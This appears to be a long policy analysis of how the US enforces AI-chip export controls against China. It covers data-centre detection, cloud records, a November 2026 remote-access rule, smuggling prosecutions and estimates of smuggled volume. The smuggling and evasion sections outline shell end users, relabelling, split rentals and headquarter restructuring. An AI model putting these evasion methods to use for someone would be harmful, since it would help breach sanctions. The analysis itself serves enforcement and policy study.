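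A more optimistic figure comes from Plan A, a proposal for a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project, which created the plan, estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The estimate relies on most data centres being very large and, for the rest, on customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others. It also assumes that both governments are helping, whereas BIS would be looking for chips that their owners, and perhaps the host government, want to keep hidden. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, or 50% more than Colossus had. In the suggestions for further work in *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project wrote that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remained substantially uncertain.

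### Which chips, and whose

Research on treaties can mislead here. If a treaty required countries to declare their AI data centres, finding an undeclared one would itself reveal a violation. US export rules allow a Chinese company to build as many data centres as it likes, provided it obtained the chips in them lawfully, so finding one is not enough to show a violation.

China plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fortune (2026). If a satellite analyst finds a new 100-megawatt building in Inner Mongolia, it is therefore probably legal. Any suspicious chips may occupy just one of several halls.

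Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguished chips at undeclared sites from unreported chips inside declared ones. Satellites can help find undeclared sites. For declared sites, Baker proposed inspections to look for unreported chips and for rooms missing from the building's plans. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise considers satellite images most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites, so in this literature images serve mainly as grounds for an inspection. The 2025 paper adds that documents from suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment could reveal a hidden site.

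The best-known Chinese example relies heavily on documents. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that companies planned to equip 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, two regions in western China, with more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The Decoder noted that the project documents did not explain how the companies would obtain the chips. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that local governments approved the projects in the last quarter of 2024 and that Bloomberg confirmed construction was under way at a site in the Gobi Desert.

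That headline overstates the evidence, because a plan to install chips is not proof of having them. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that former Biden administration officials estimated there were closer to 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in all of China. The companies may have been exaggerating to win cheap land and electricity, or they may have had a supplier in mind, and satellite images cannot show which.

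About 70% of the planned chips, some 80,500, belonged to a single project. They would draw about 120 megawatts, so the finished buildings would be easy to see. The other 34,500 would need about 52 megawatts in total. Even if they were spread over only ten sites, each site would average about 5 megawatts, too little to detect reliably. For the large project and the small ones, the information on which chips were planned came from the approval papers.

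Public tenders have also openly named the chips that buyers wanted. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes one from a company owned by a county government in Jiangsu, which sought 48 servers containing 384 H200s. At 12 kilowatts each, the servers would draw less than 0.6 megawatts, making the installation too small to notice from orbit. Another tender, in the Xinjiang city of Urumqi, outlined a hub with more than 8,000 restricted chips, enough to draw about 12 megawatts. The buyers published these details because they saw no reason to hide them. American officials can use such tenders as long as buyers keep disclosing the chips, but a buyer can leave a chip's name out of a tender far more easily than it can hide a cooling tower.

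Even knowing the chip model would not show that anyone had broken the law. BIS can now license H200 exports to China, so an H200 in Urumqi might be smuggled or licensed. Telling which requires a serial number and a sales record. In Malaysia or Singapore, whether the export was legal may depend on who ultimately owns the company that bought the servers, which can't be seen from the air either.

The uncertainty is just as great for China as a whole. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates that both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk was confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude. It attributed most of the uncertainty to chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad, the two things regulators most need to measure to enforce the export rules.

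A data centre's fans and substations look the same whoever is renting its chips, so use from abroad cannot be seen from outside. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes cannot show who uses it, or how much of it they use, because rental agreements are often secret. The owner and the user can be different companies. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the first Colossus site, which SpaceXAI owns.

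## What cloud operators know, and customers who rent from afar

Satellite images don't show who is renting a data centre's chips, but the cloud provider should know. Glueck's third premise is that cloud providers closely monitor the chips in commercial clouds because those chips earn revenue. Revenue gives a provider good reason to know which chips are working and which customer owes money for them. It gives the provider much less reason to find out who owns that customer, and a large enough contract gives it some reason not to ask.

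### What a provider records

Providers keep most of their records to bill customers and keep the machines running. Heim, Fist and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that much of this information could also help enforce rules on AI.

| Record | Why the provider keeps it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and contract | To know whom to bill, and whom to sue | Who owns the customer, and whether it is renting for somebody else |
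| Payments | To collect revenue | Where the payer got the money |
| Chips reserved and hours used | To calculate the bill | What the chips were computing |
| Power, temperature and load of each server | To find faults and prevent overheating | Which model or data the customer was using |
| Volume and timing of network traffic | To avoid congestion and charge for data | The content, if encrypted, and the true location of a user who connects through a relay |

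How much a provider knows depends on what it rents out. A provider that runs customers' programs through its own software can measure the load on every chip. If customers rent whole machines and control all the software on them, the provider can measure little more than electricity use and network traffic. If customers bring their own servers and rent only space, power and cooling, the provider may not even know which chips are in the racks.

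Still, a cloud provider is much better placed than a chip seller to control how chips are used. Heim and Egan (2023) explain why in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to BIS. An exporter has no direct control over who uses a chip, or for what, once the chip is sold. A cloud provider can keep checking who its customer is, watch how much computing power the customer uses, and cut off access at any time. Glueck's premise is sound, at least for the chips themselves.

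### Estimating the work from the bill

Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that providers could determine what type of work a customer is running and how much computing it has used without reading the customer's code or data.

Training and inference can be told apart because they use the hardware differently. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with the servers exchanging results at regular intervals and sending little data outside the data centre. During inference, when a company runs a finished model for the public, the load rises and falls with users' daily activity, and most of the traffic is their questions and the model's answers. A program that monitors power and traffic could learn to distinguish these patterns.

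In 2024 this was a judgement about what providers could probably develop, not a proven tool. Heim and colleagues listed resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. A customer willing to pay for the wasted time could disguise a training run with pauses or pointless calculations. Training has also become harder to distinguish from inference, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks many times and rewarding the successes, and generating those attempts is inference. In 2024 providers also couldn't determine finer details, such as which data a customer trained on, unless they could inspect the customer's code and data.

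The amount of computing is easier to estimate:

Operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. An H100's peak speed at 16 bits is about 989 trillion operations a second, and 40% is a reasonable utilisation for a well-run training job. The total is then:

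1,000 × 2,160 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 operations

That is about a twentieth of the estimate for training GPT-5.

The provider can take the number of chips and hours from the customer's bill, but it has to measure or assume the utilisation. At 30% the total would be 2.3 × 10^24, and at 50% it would be 3.8 × 10^24. The provider may not know the bit length either. If the customer worked at 8 bits, the peak speed would double and so would the estimate.

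These uncertainties matter less when judging whether a customer *could* have trained a very large model. Had all 1,000 chips run at their full 8-bit speed for the entire 90 days, they would have performed about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. That is well below 10^26, a reporting threshold the US government once set. The provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that the customer didn't reach that threshold on its chips, but the bill doesn't show what the customer rented elsewhere.

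### What reaches the regulator

BIS does not automatically receive any of these records. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 would have given the US government some of them. As Heim and Egan describe it, the order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would also have had to identify their customers. The department had proposed these rules but not completed them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

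To check on smaller customers, Heim and Egan also wanted American providers to tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region. These reports would show a sudden rise in Chinese rentals even if every contract was small. Providers would also share the names of customers approaching the threshold, in case one had split its work among several clouds.

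To protect customers' privacy, the providers could compare names through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties only the entries their lists share. This would catch a company that used the same name with every provider, but not one that rented through differently named subsidiaries, unless the providers had first traced those subsidiaries to the same parent.

Without a standing duty for cloud operators to report, BIS has to ask them for information. That is feasible with an American provider, which has a compliance department, must answer a subpoena and has a lot to lose. But a small operator in Malaysia or Indonesia may depend on a single tenant for nearly all its revenue, and local law governs what it can disclose about that tenant. The strongest pressure BIS can apply is usually to threaten the operator's supply of new chips. Heim and colleagues considered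 international adoption essential to their scheme, because AI work could otherwise move to countries with less oversight.

So premise 3 describes Oracle reasonably well, but it is a poor fit for the small foreign operators that a Chinese customer would most likely rent from if it wanted to avoid questions.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy one of Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

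The reasoning was that an export requires something to leave the country, such as a machine or a downloaded copy of a program. BIS took the same view of software that foreigners used on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A customer who rents a GPU receives only the results of its calculations. Those results can include an AI model worth more than the machine that produced it, which few people are likely to have expected in 2009.

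Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that Chinese organisations could use this gap to develop high-risk AI without owning the chips. Such an organisation could train a model on rented machines abroad and download the result.

Renting chips abroad can help a Chinese developer even if the developer trains nothing important on them. Heim and Egan thought that Chinese companies might free their chips at home for training by sending many smaller tasks to foreign clouds, where no single rental would look alarming.

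Remote access also undermines the simple compliance check of seeing whether the chips are where they should be. Suppose an operator in Johor, in southern Malaysia, rents its entire cluster to a company in Beijing. An inspector could open every rack and find the right serial number on every server. Software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which can report a chip's location to its owner, would confirm that nothing had moved. Neither check would reveal that engineers in Beijing were using the cluster much as they would use a local one.

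BIS recognised this risk before it acted on overseas rentals. According to the Federal Register, the know-your-customer checks it required for H200-class sales to China were meant to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. So for most of 2026, a licensed data centre in China had to screen its remote users, while a data centre in Malaysia could rent the same chips to a Chinese company without asking BIS.

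### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its rule on remote access on 19 November 2026. It had announced the rule a few days earlier as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment.

News reports gave various dates because several periods run from publication. Morrison Foerster sets them out from the text:

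- **19 November 2026:** The rule took effect.
- **30 days later:** A conditional allowance for shipments already on their way ends. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the last day as 21 December, presumably because the thirtieth day is a Saturday.
- **19 January 2027:** The comment period closes.
- **17 February 2027:** The 90 days end for data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. By then they must have a licence if they want to continue.

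Under the rule, BIS now controls the movement of chips to a data centre that will provide remote access. It has not declared that renting out a chip is an export, so AIAIAI.FYI is using shorthand when it describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The difference determines whom the rule can reach. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without, on its face, entirely overturning it.

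#### Who needs a licence

The duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. Suppose a Taiwanese company sells AI servers to an operator in Japan. The sale ordinarily needs no licence, because Japan is not one of the five countries for which the same rule introduced a general licence requirement. But the seller now needs one if it knows that the operator will use the servers to provide significant computing power to a company in Beijing.

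Even if the original sale was innocent, the operator may need a licence later, for example if it bought the servers for Japanese customers and then rents them to the Beijing company. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers this kind of change in use, whether or not the operator was a party to the original export.

Sellers also cannot avoid US controls by building the chips into a foreign product. Under the usual *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product can fall outside those controls if American content makes up a small enough share of its value. That exemption does not apply to reexports or transfers when someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

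#### What counts as significant

Computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, which would fill 95 standard servers. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is only about 330 chips.

At 1.5 kilowatts each, 758 H100s draw about 1.1 megawatts. A data centre just over the BIS threshold could therefore have the electricity demand and cooling equipment of a hotel, and overhead imagery would be unlikely to reveal it. At that size, BIS must rely almost entirely on what operators know and are willing to disclose.

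At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the limit of 758 H100s would allow about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5. That is too little to compete at the frontier, but plenty for adapting an existing model or running one for many users.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a data centre provides and not on how long customers use them. This makes it easier to apply than a limit on total operations, because an operator can count chips without studying anyone's workload. The rule is less clear about which customers' chips to count together, but its wording suggests that BIS will combine the computing power a data centre provides to all its Chinese customers. Ten customers with 100 H100s each would then exceed the limit.

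BIS also adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Most cloud companies connect their sites to some degree. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the way BIS adds up computing power to be a major subject of comments.

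#### Who counts as Chinese

As with chip sales, the test is whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, so a French company's office in Shanghai does not count as Chinese. The test also covers computing provided "to or for" such companies, which seems broad enough to include a middleman who rents on their behalf.

Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the curbs exempt recommendation systems for online shops and social media. There is a clear commercial reason for this, since a Chinese-owned shopping app needs a great deal of computing power to choose what to show its customers abroad.

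But this exemption depends on what the chips are computing, which operators know least about. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, can use the same GPUs for its huge recommendation systems and for developing its language models. An operator could ask for a written assurance, or try to distinguish the workloads by their power use and traffic. Distinguishing them is likely to be harder than telling training from inference, because both kinds of system involve training and inference.

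#### What the seller and operator must know

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the intended use at the time of the transaction. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use, and BIS can infer it from a company's deliberate failure to look. A server maker whose customer is building a cluster for an unnamed tenant therefore takes a legal risk if it does not ask who the tenant is, though the answer may be a convincing lie.

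The rule sets a different kind of penalty for operators that were already serving Chinese customers. Those without a licence after 90 days "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that plans to expand or needs replacement chips, but much less so for one content to run its existing cluster until it wears out.

The rule also appears to leave a gap inside the United States. Export law applies to goods that leave the country or move within or between foreign countries. A chip in Virginia does neither when its owner rents it to a company in Beijing, so the rule does not seem to require a licence. The gap may be tolerable because BIS can question American providers more easily, but it is an odd result for a policy against remote access.

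### Subsidiaries, shell companies and resellers

A know-your-customer check works well on a customer that isn't hiding. If the Singapore arm of a large Beijing company signs a contract in its own name, the company register and the parent's accounts will usually show the connection. Before November 2026 Chinese companies had little legal reason to conceal such rentals, but those that want to rent more than the limit now have a strong one.

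Suppose a new company in Thailand asks to rent 1,000 H100s. It has two Thai directors, and its only shareholder is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, where the public cannot freely look up a company's owners. The operator can require the company to declare its owners, but a company trying to hide them could lie.

Other signs may be more useful. The Thai company has no products and no obvious need for 1,000 GPUs. A third party pays its bills, and its users connect during Shenzhen office hours. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, and a competent evader would avoid some of them. Together they might amount to awareness of a high probability, and then the operator could not claim ignorance. That legal risk matters to the operator only if it expects BIS to examine its files.

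Resellers create a different difficulty, because only they know who the users are. An operator might rent 5,000 chips to a genuine cloud company in Singapore, with offices and local owners, which sublets them to its own customers. The operator has checked the company properly and found nothing wrong. The words "to or for" probably bring the company's customers within the rule, but the operator could learn who they are only by making the reseller disclose them, and their identities are usually its most closely guarded commercial secret.

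A Chinese developer could also stay under the limit at each site. If ten unrelated operators each rented it 750 H100s, none would exceed 12 million TPP. At the utilisation assumed above, the 7,500 chips could perform as many operations as GPT-5's training in eight to nine months, ignoring any losses from dividing the work. Connecting the ten sites for a single training run would arguably make them linked data centres, but the operators would have no way of knowing that they were part of it.

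Companies may restructure to avoid the headquarters test. A start-up might move its legal seat and senior managers to Singapore while most of its engineers stay in Shanghai. A genuine move may take the company outside the rule, but if the move exists only on paper, somebody has to prove that, and a data-centre operator is not well equipped to do so.

### Is restricting rentals a good idea?

The case for the rule is that a developer gets the same model whether the chips are in Beijing or Johor, so it makes little sense to ban buying them but allow renting any number of them. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule might also help the department answer its critics.

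Heim and Egan made the best case for leaving more of the rental market open. A provider can switch off a rented chip, but nobody can recall one that has reached China. In 2023 they advised BIS to identify large customers and bar only those on its Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. They argued that banning whole countries would take business from American providers, encourage China to develop its own technology, and push customers towards less regulated clouds.

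Part of this argument is out of date. Heim and Egan reasoned that the models of 2023 had not yet proved dangerous enough to justify strong restrictions, and that the government could tighten access quickly once they did. They were also writing about American providers, while the November rule applies to the chips wherever they are. A Chinese customer therefore cannot avoid it just by choosing a Malaysian cloud over an American one.

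A Chinese developer that loses a legal rental has more reason to buy smuggled chips, and BIS would then have no provider to question and no access to cut off. BIS could take a middle course by granting licences on condition that operators report who is using the chips and how much. How well the rule works may depend more on these licensing decisions than on the threshold.

Early evidence suggests that the rule has had a large commercial effect. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December. This total does not measure how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, since some delayed contracts may go ahead under licence. SemiAnalysis also thought that Chinese developers might move training back to China and keep running their models overseas. That would make sense under this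 kind of threshold, because inference is easy to divide among small sites. It would also keep their chips in China for training, much as Heim and Egan feared.

Lawyers also complain about how the rule treats past conduct. As late as May 2026, BIS (2026) told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing use if they were otherwise following the regulations. Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about whether earlier deployments for Chinese remote users were legal. Companies that relied on a position BIS had held since 2009 have good grounds to object if the agency tries to punish them for doing so.

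The rule was also written outside BIS. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen with a BIS rule before. BIS officials will have to explain and enforce terms they did not choose. They will also have to watch foreign governments, because the rule provides for import restrictions, new licence requirements and additions to the Entity List in response to countries that tolerate evasion.

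### The bill in Congress

Because the rule works by controlling the movement of chips, it does little to constrain an operator that already has all the chips it wants. Congress could change this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS could then require a licence for remote access itself, regardless of when the chips arrived.

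The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article dated 4 December (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), listed it as still pending. Even if it becomes law, BIS will still have to find out who the customer is.

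## How chips are smuggled, and how many

Glueck's fourth premise, from January 2025, is that nobody could divert or pool enough GPUs to cause concern without getting caught. American prosecutors allege that by then a group including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro had been working for more than a year to send Nvidia chips to China. They did not announce charges until March 2026. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre where Feldgoise works, says that chips are indisputably being diverted to China but that the exact volume is unknown.

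### The usual route

Most of the known schemes follow roughly the same steps:

1. A buyer in China places an order with a broker.
2. The broker finds or sets up a company in a country that can receive the chips without a US licence.
3. That company orders servers and tells the manufacturer that it will be the end user.
4. After delivery, a freight company repacks the servers and ships them to China, often with papers that describe them as ordinary computer parts.

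The smuggling depends mostly on the lie in step 3. If it succeeds, the sale looks legal, so nobody applies for a licence and BIS has no reason to look at it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described a small and a large version of this route in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In the small version, shell companies buy modest lots from resellers in several countries. In the large version, smugglers set up a working cloud company, buy directly from a server maker or chip designer, and send on part of what they receive. A cloud company is a good front because it has an ordinary reason to buy thousands of GPUs, and some of its servers may be where they should be.

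Smuggling has been profitable partly because the legal alternative was poor value. Until April 2025, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with the export rules. They imported almost $18 billion worth, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent from the manufacturer, by Epoch AI's figures, so a smuggler could double the price and still undercut the H20. This comparison slightly understates the H20's value, because its large memory makes it better at running models than its speed suggests.

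### The cases in court

| Case | Quantity and value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty pleas from one man and his company, October 2025; charges against two more men, announced December 2025 |
| Super Micro staff and brokers, New York | $2.5 billion of servers bought in 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks | Charges against three men, March 2026; guilty plea from one, October 2026; charges against a fourth, December 2026 |
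| Orders through Thailand, Georgia | 750 servers worth $170 million, never delivered | Charges against three men, March 2026 |
| San Gabriel Valley company, California | More than $300 million of servers | Owner's arrest on a three-count indictment, October 2026 |
| Aperia and others, Singapore | 917 servers in the latest charges | Charges against five people and six companies, the latest in November 2026 |

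The New York case is by far the largest. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, told a Southeast Asian company which servers to order. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants allegedly used decoy servers to deceive inspectors.

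The company's purchases totalled $2.5 billion, but prosecutors have not traced all of them to China. They allege that $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025. At Epoch AI's ratio of chips to dollars for this case, that would be about 16,000 GPUs, or 29,000 H100-equivalents. This is nearly 40 times the amount BIS now considers "significant" when a data centre rents chips to Chinese companies.

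Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). On 8 December prosecutors announced a new version of the indictment, which adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese national who allegedly used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese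 missile and radar systems.

In the Operation Gatekeeper case, smugglers bought chips inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling, and the scheme received more than $50 million in transfers from China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Workers for another defendant, Fanyue Gong, allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The $160 million figure includes attempted exports. Epoch AI infers from the plea deal that 1,776 chips reached China. Even at the $50,000 a chip that one smuggler reportedly charged, those would be worth less than $90 million.

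The Thai orders are the best evidence for Glueck's side. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a $170 million order that a Thai company supposedly placed in October 2023. The server maker noticed that the people copied into the emails included someone who ran a China-based company but nobody from the Thai company. The chip designer then tried to verify the end user and could not. The sale fell through, as did a second order for 500 servers. The checks worked, but these smugglers were careless and had discussed forged documents by text message.

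The California case is at an earlier stage. The US Department of Justice alleges in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that the servers went to China.

*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that Singapore prosecutors charged three executives of the Aperia group with conspiring to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. The executives allegedly told these suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro went on to Malaysia. Because the alleged crime is the false statement, a conviction may not require proof that anything reached China.

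Singapore charged Shi Bingzhe and two companies over the 917 servers on 13 November 2026. Police allege that the companies acquired the servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, which EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates to between May 2024 and February 2025. If each server held eight GPUs, the total would be 7,336 chips, but the authorities have said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips. Malaysia is also investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

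Glueck could fairly point out that all these people were caught, but the first charges in the New York case came almost two and a half years after the scheme allegedly began around October 2023. The Singapore investigation started with an anonymous tip, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), and not because a supplier or cloud provider noticed missing chips. Catching smugglers late does not bring the chips back, though it can still deter others and close a route.

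### What trade records show

Prosecutions cover only schemes that investigators can build a case against. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, looked instead for traces of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers.

C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often a small item in a contract worth millions, and the sellers were companies without obvious credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

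The 50 shipments are small, averaging $268,000 each, roughly the price of a single server. Together they are worth about half a percent of the purchases in the New York case. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and considers its totals almost certainly too low. The study is therefore good evidence that the routes exist and that military-linked buyers use them, but poor evidence of how many chips are smuggled this way.

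Comparing two countries' records of the same trade may give a better idea of volume. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices and mix of chips in the New York case, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 GPUs.

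A false declaration is more likely on the Malaysian side, because selling these chips is legal inside China and an importer there has less reason to misdeclare them. But such gaps also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them. A Malaysian server that reaches China through a warehouse in a third country can therefore appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China. Some of the servers may also contain no controlled chips.

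Nvidia's accounts are even easier to misread. Caro points out that in fiscal 2025 Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue in Singapore but sent less than 2% of shipments there. The gap comes to at least $21 billion. The chips behind it were delivered elsewhere, but an analyst who mistook invoices for deliveries could conclude that they had vanished from Singapore. A Singaporean minister put physical deliveries to the country at under 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne.

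The low shipment figure does not rule out smuggling through Singapore either. CNAS cites reports that the first Singapore charges involved $390 million of transactions. That is less than 2% of what Nvidia billed there in fiscal 2025, but it could be a substantial share of what was shipped there.

Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. This is closer to how the US rules classify a buyer, but Nvidia's customer is often a server maker, and the company acknowledges that the locations of the end customer and the shipment may differ from that of the headquarters.

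### From known cases to a total

CNAS and Epoch AI have both estimated how much smuggling took place, including undetected smuggling. Each used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and records the range of results.

#### The CNAS model

CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model simulates both versions of the smuggling route, with inputs such as the number of cloud companies acting as fronts and the size of their orders. Where possible, CNAS took these inputs from investigations by six news outlets.

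It accounts for undetected smuggling through guesses about how many smugglers there are and how many chips each one handles, rather than by applying a single detection rate to the known cases. Epoch AI, which borrowed part of the method, used a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, if 75 sellers each handled 1,600 chips, the total would be 120,000.

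As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate and several may advertise the same chips.

#### The Epoch AI model

Epoch AI made two estimates of the same quantity. The first starts with diversion, the point at which chips leave legal supply chains. Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and for smuggling that nobody had found:

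Total smuggled = alleged amount × share that is accurate ÷ share detected

For the Super Micro case, Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China. For Megaspeed it allowed anything from none to all of about 50,000 missing chips. Taking the middle of both ranges and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumed that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate, which leaves roughly 150,000. Everything then depends on the share detected:

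| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents | Never detected |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| A quarter | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| A tenth | 1,500,000 | 1,350,000 |

Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. The median in its full simulation was about 530,000 for this side.

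The second estimate starts with resale inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each handles, as CNAS did, and adds an allowance for chips that end users import directly. *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 sellers in 2024 and spoke to 25, and one seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. This method gave a median of about 700,000.

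Because most smuggled chips pass through both stages, Epoch AI averaged the two estimates instead of adding them, and gave the diversion estimate more weight. Its median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

#### Where "over 450,000" comes from

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name its source. Two published estimates are close to this figure. Epoch AI's median estimate for those years is 466,000 chips, with a range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

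Epoch AI is the more likely source, because its figure counts chips and Tavenner's article mentions Epoch AI's model. However, the two numbers do not confirm each other. Many of Epoch AI's 466,000 chips are newer and faster than an H100, so together they amount to 663,000 H100-equivalents, almost 50% more than ChinaTalk's estimate.

### How much computing power is that?

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
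|---|---|
| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median | 660,000 |
| H20s that China imported before the April 2025 restriction | 220,000 |
| Google's data centre in Omaha | 199,000 |
| Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips, third quarter of 2026 | 2,000,000 |

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips gave China three times as much computing power as the H20 did. They made up roughly a third of China's total computing power, but only about 3% of the world's. The TPU shipments that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 came to three times the smuggled total in a single quarter.

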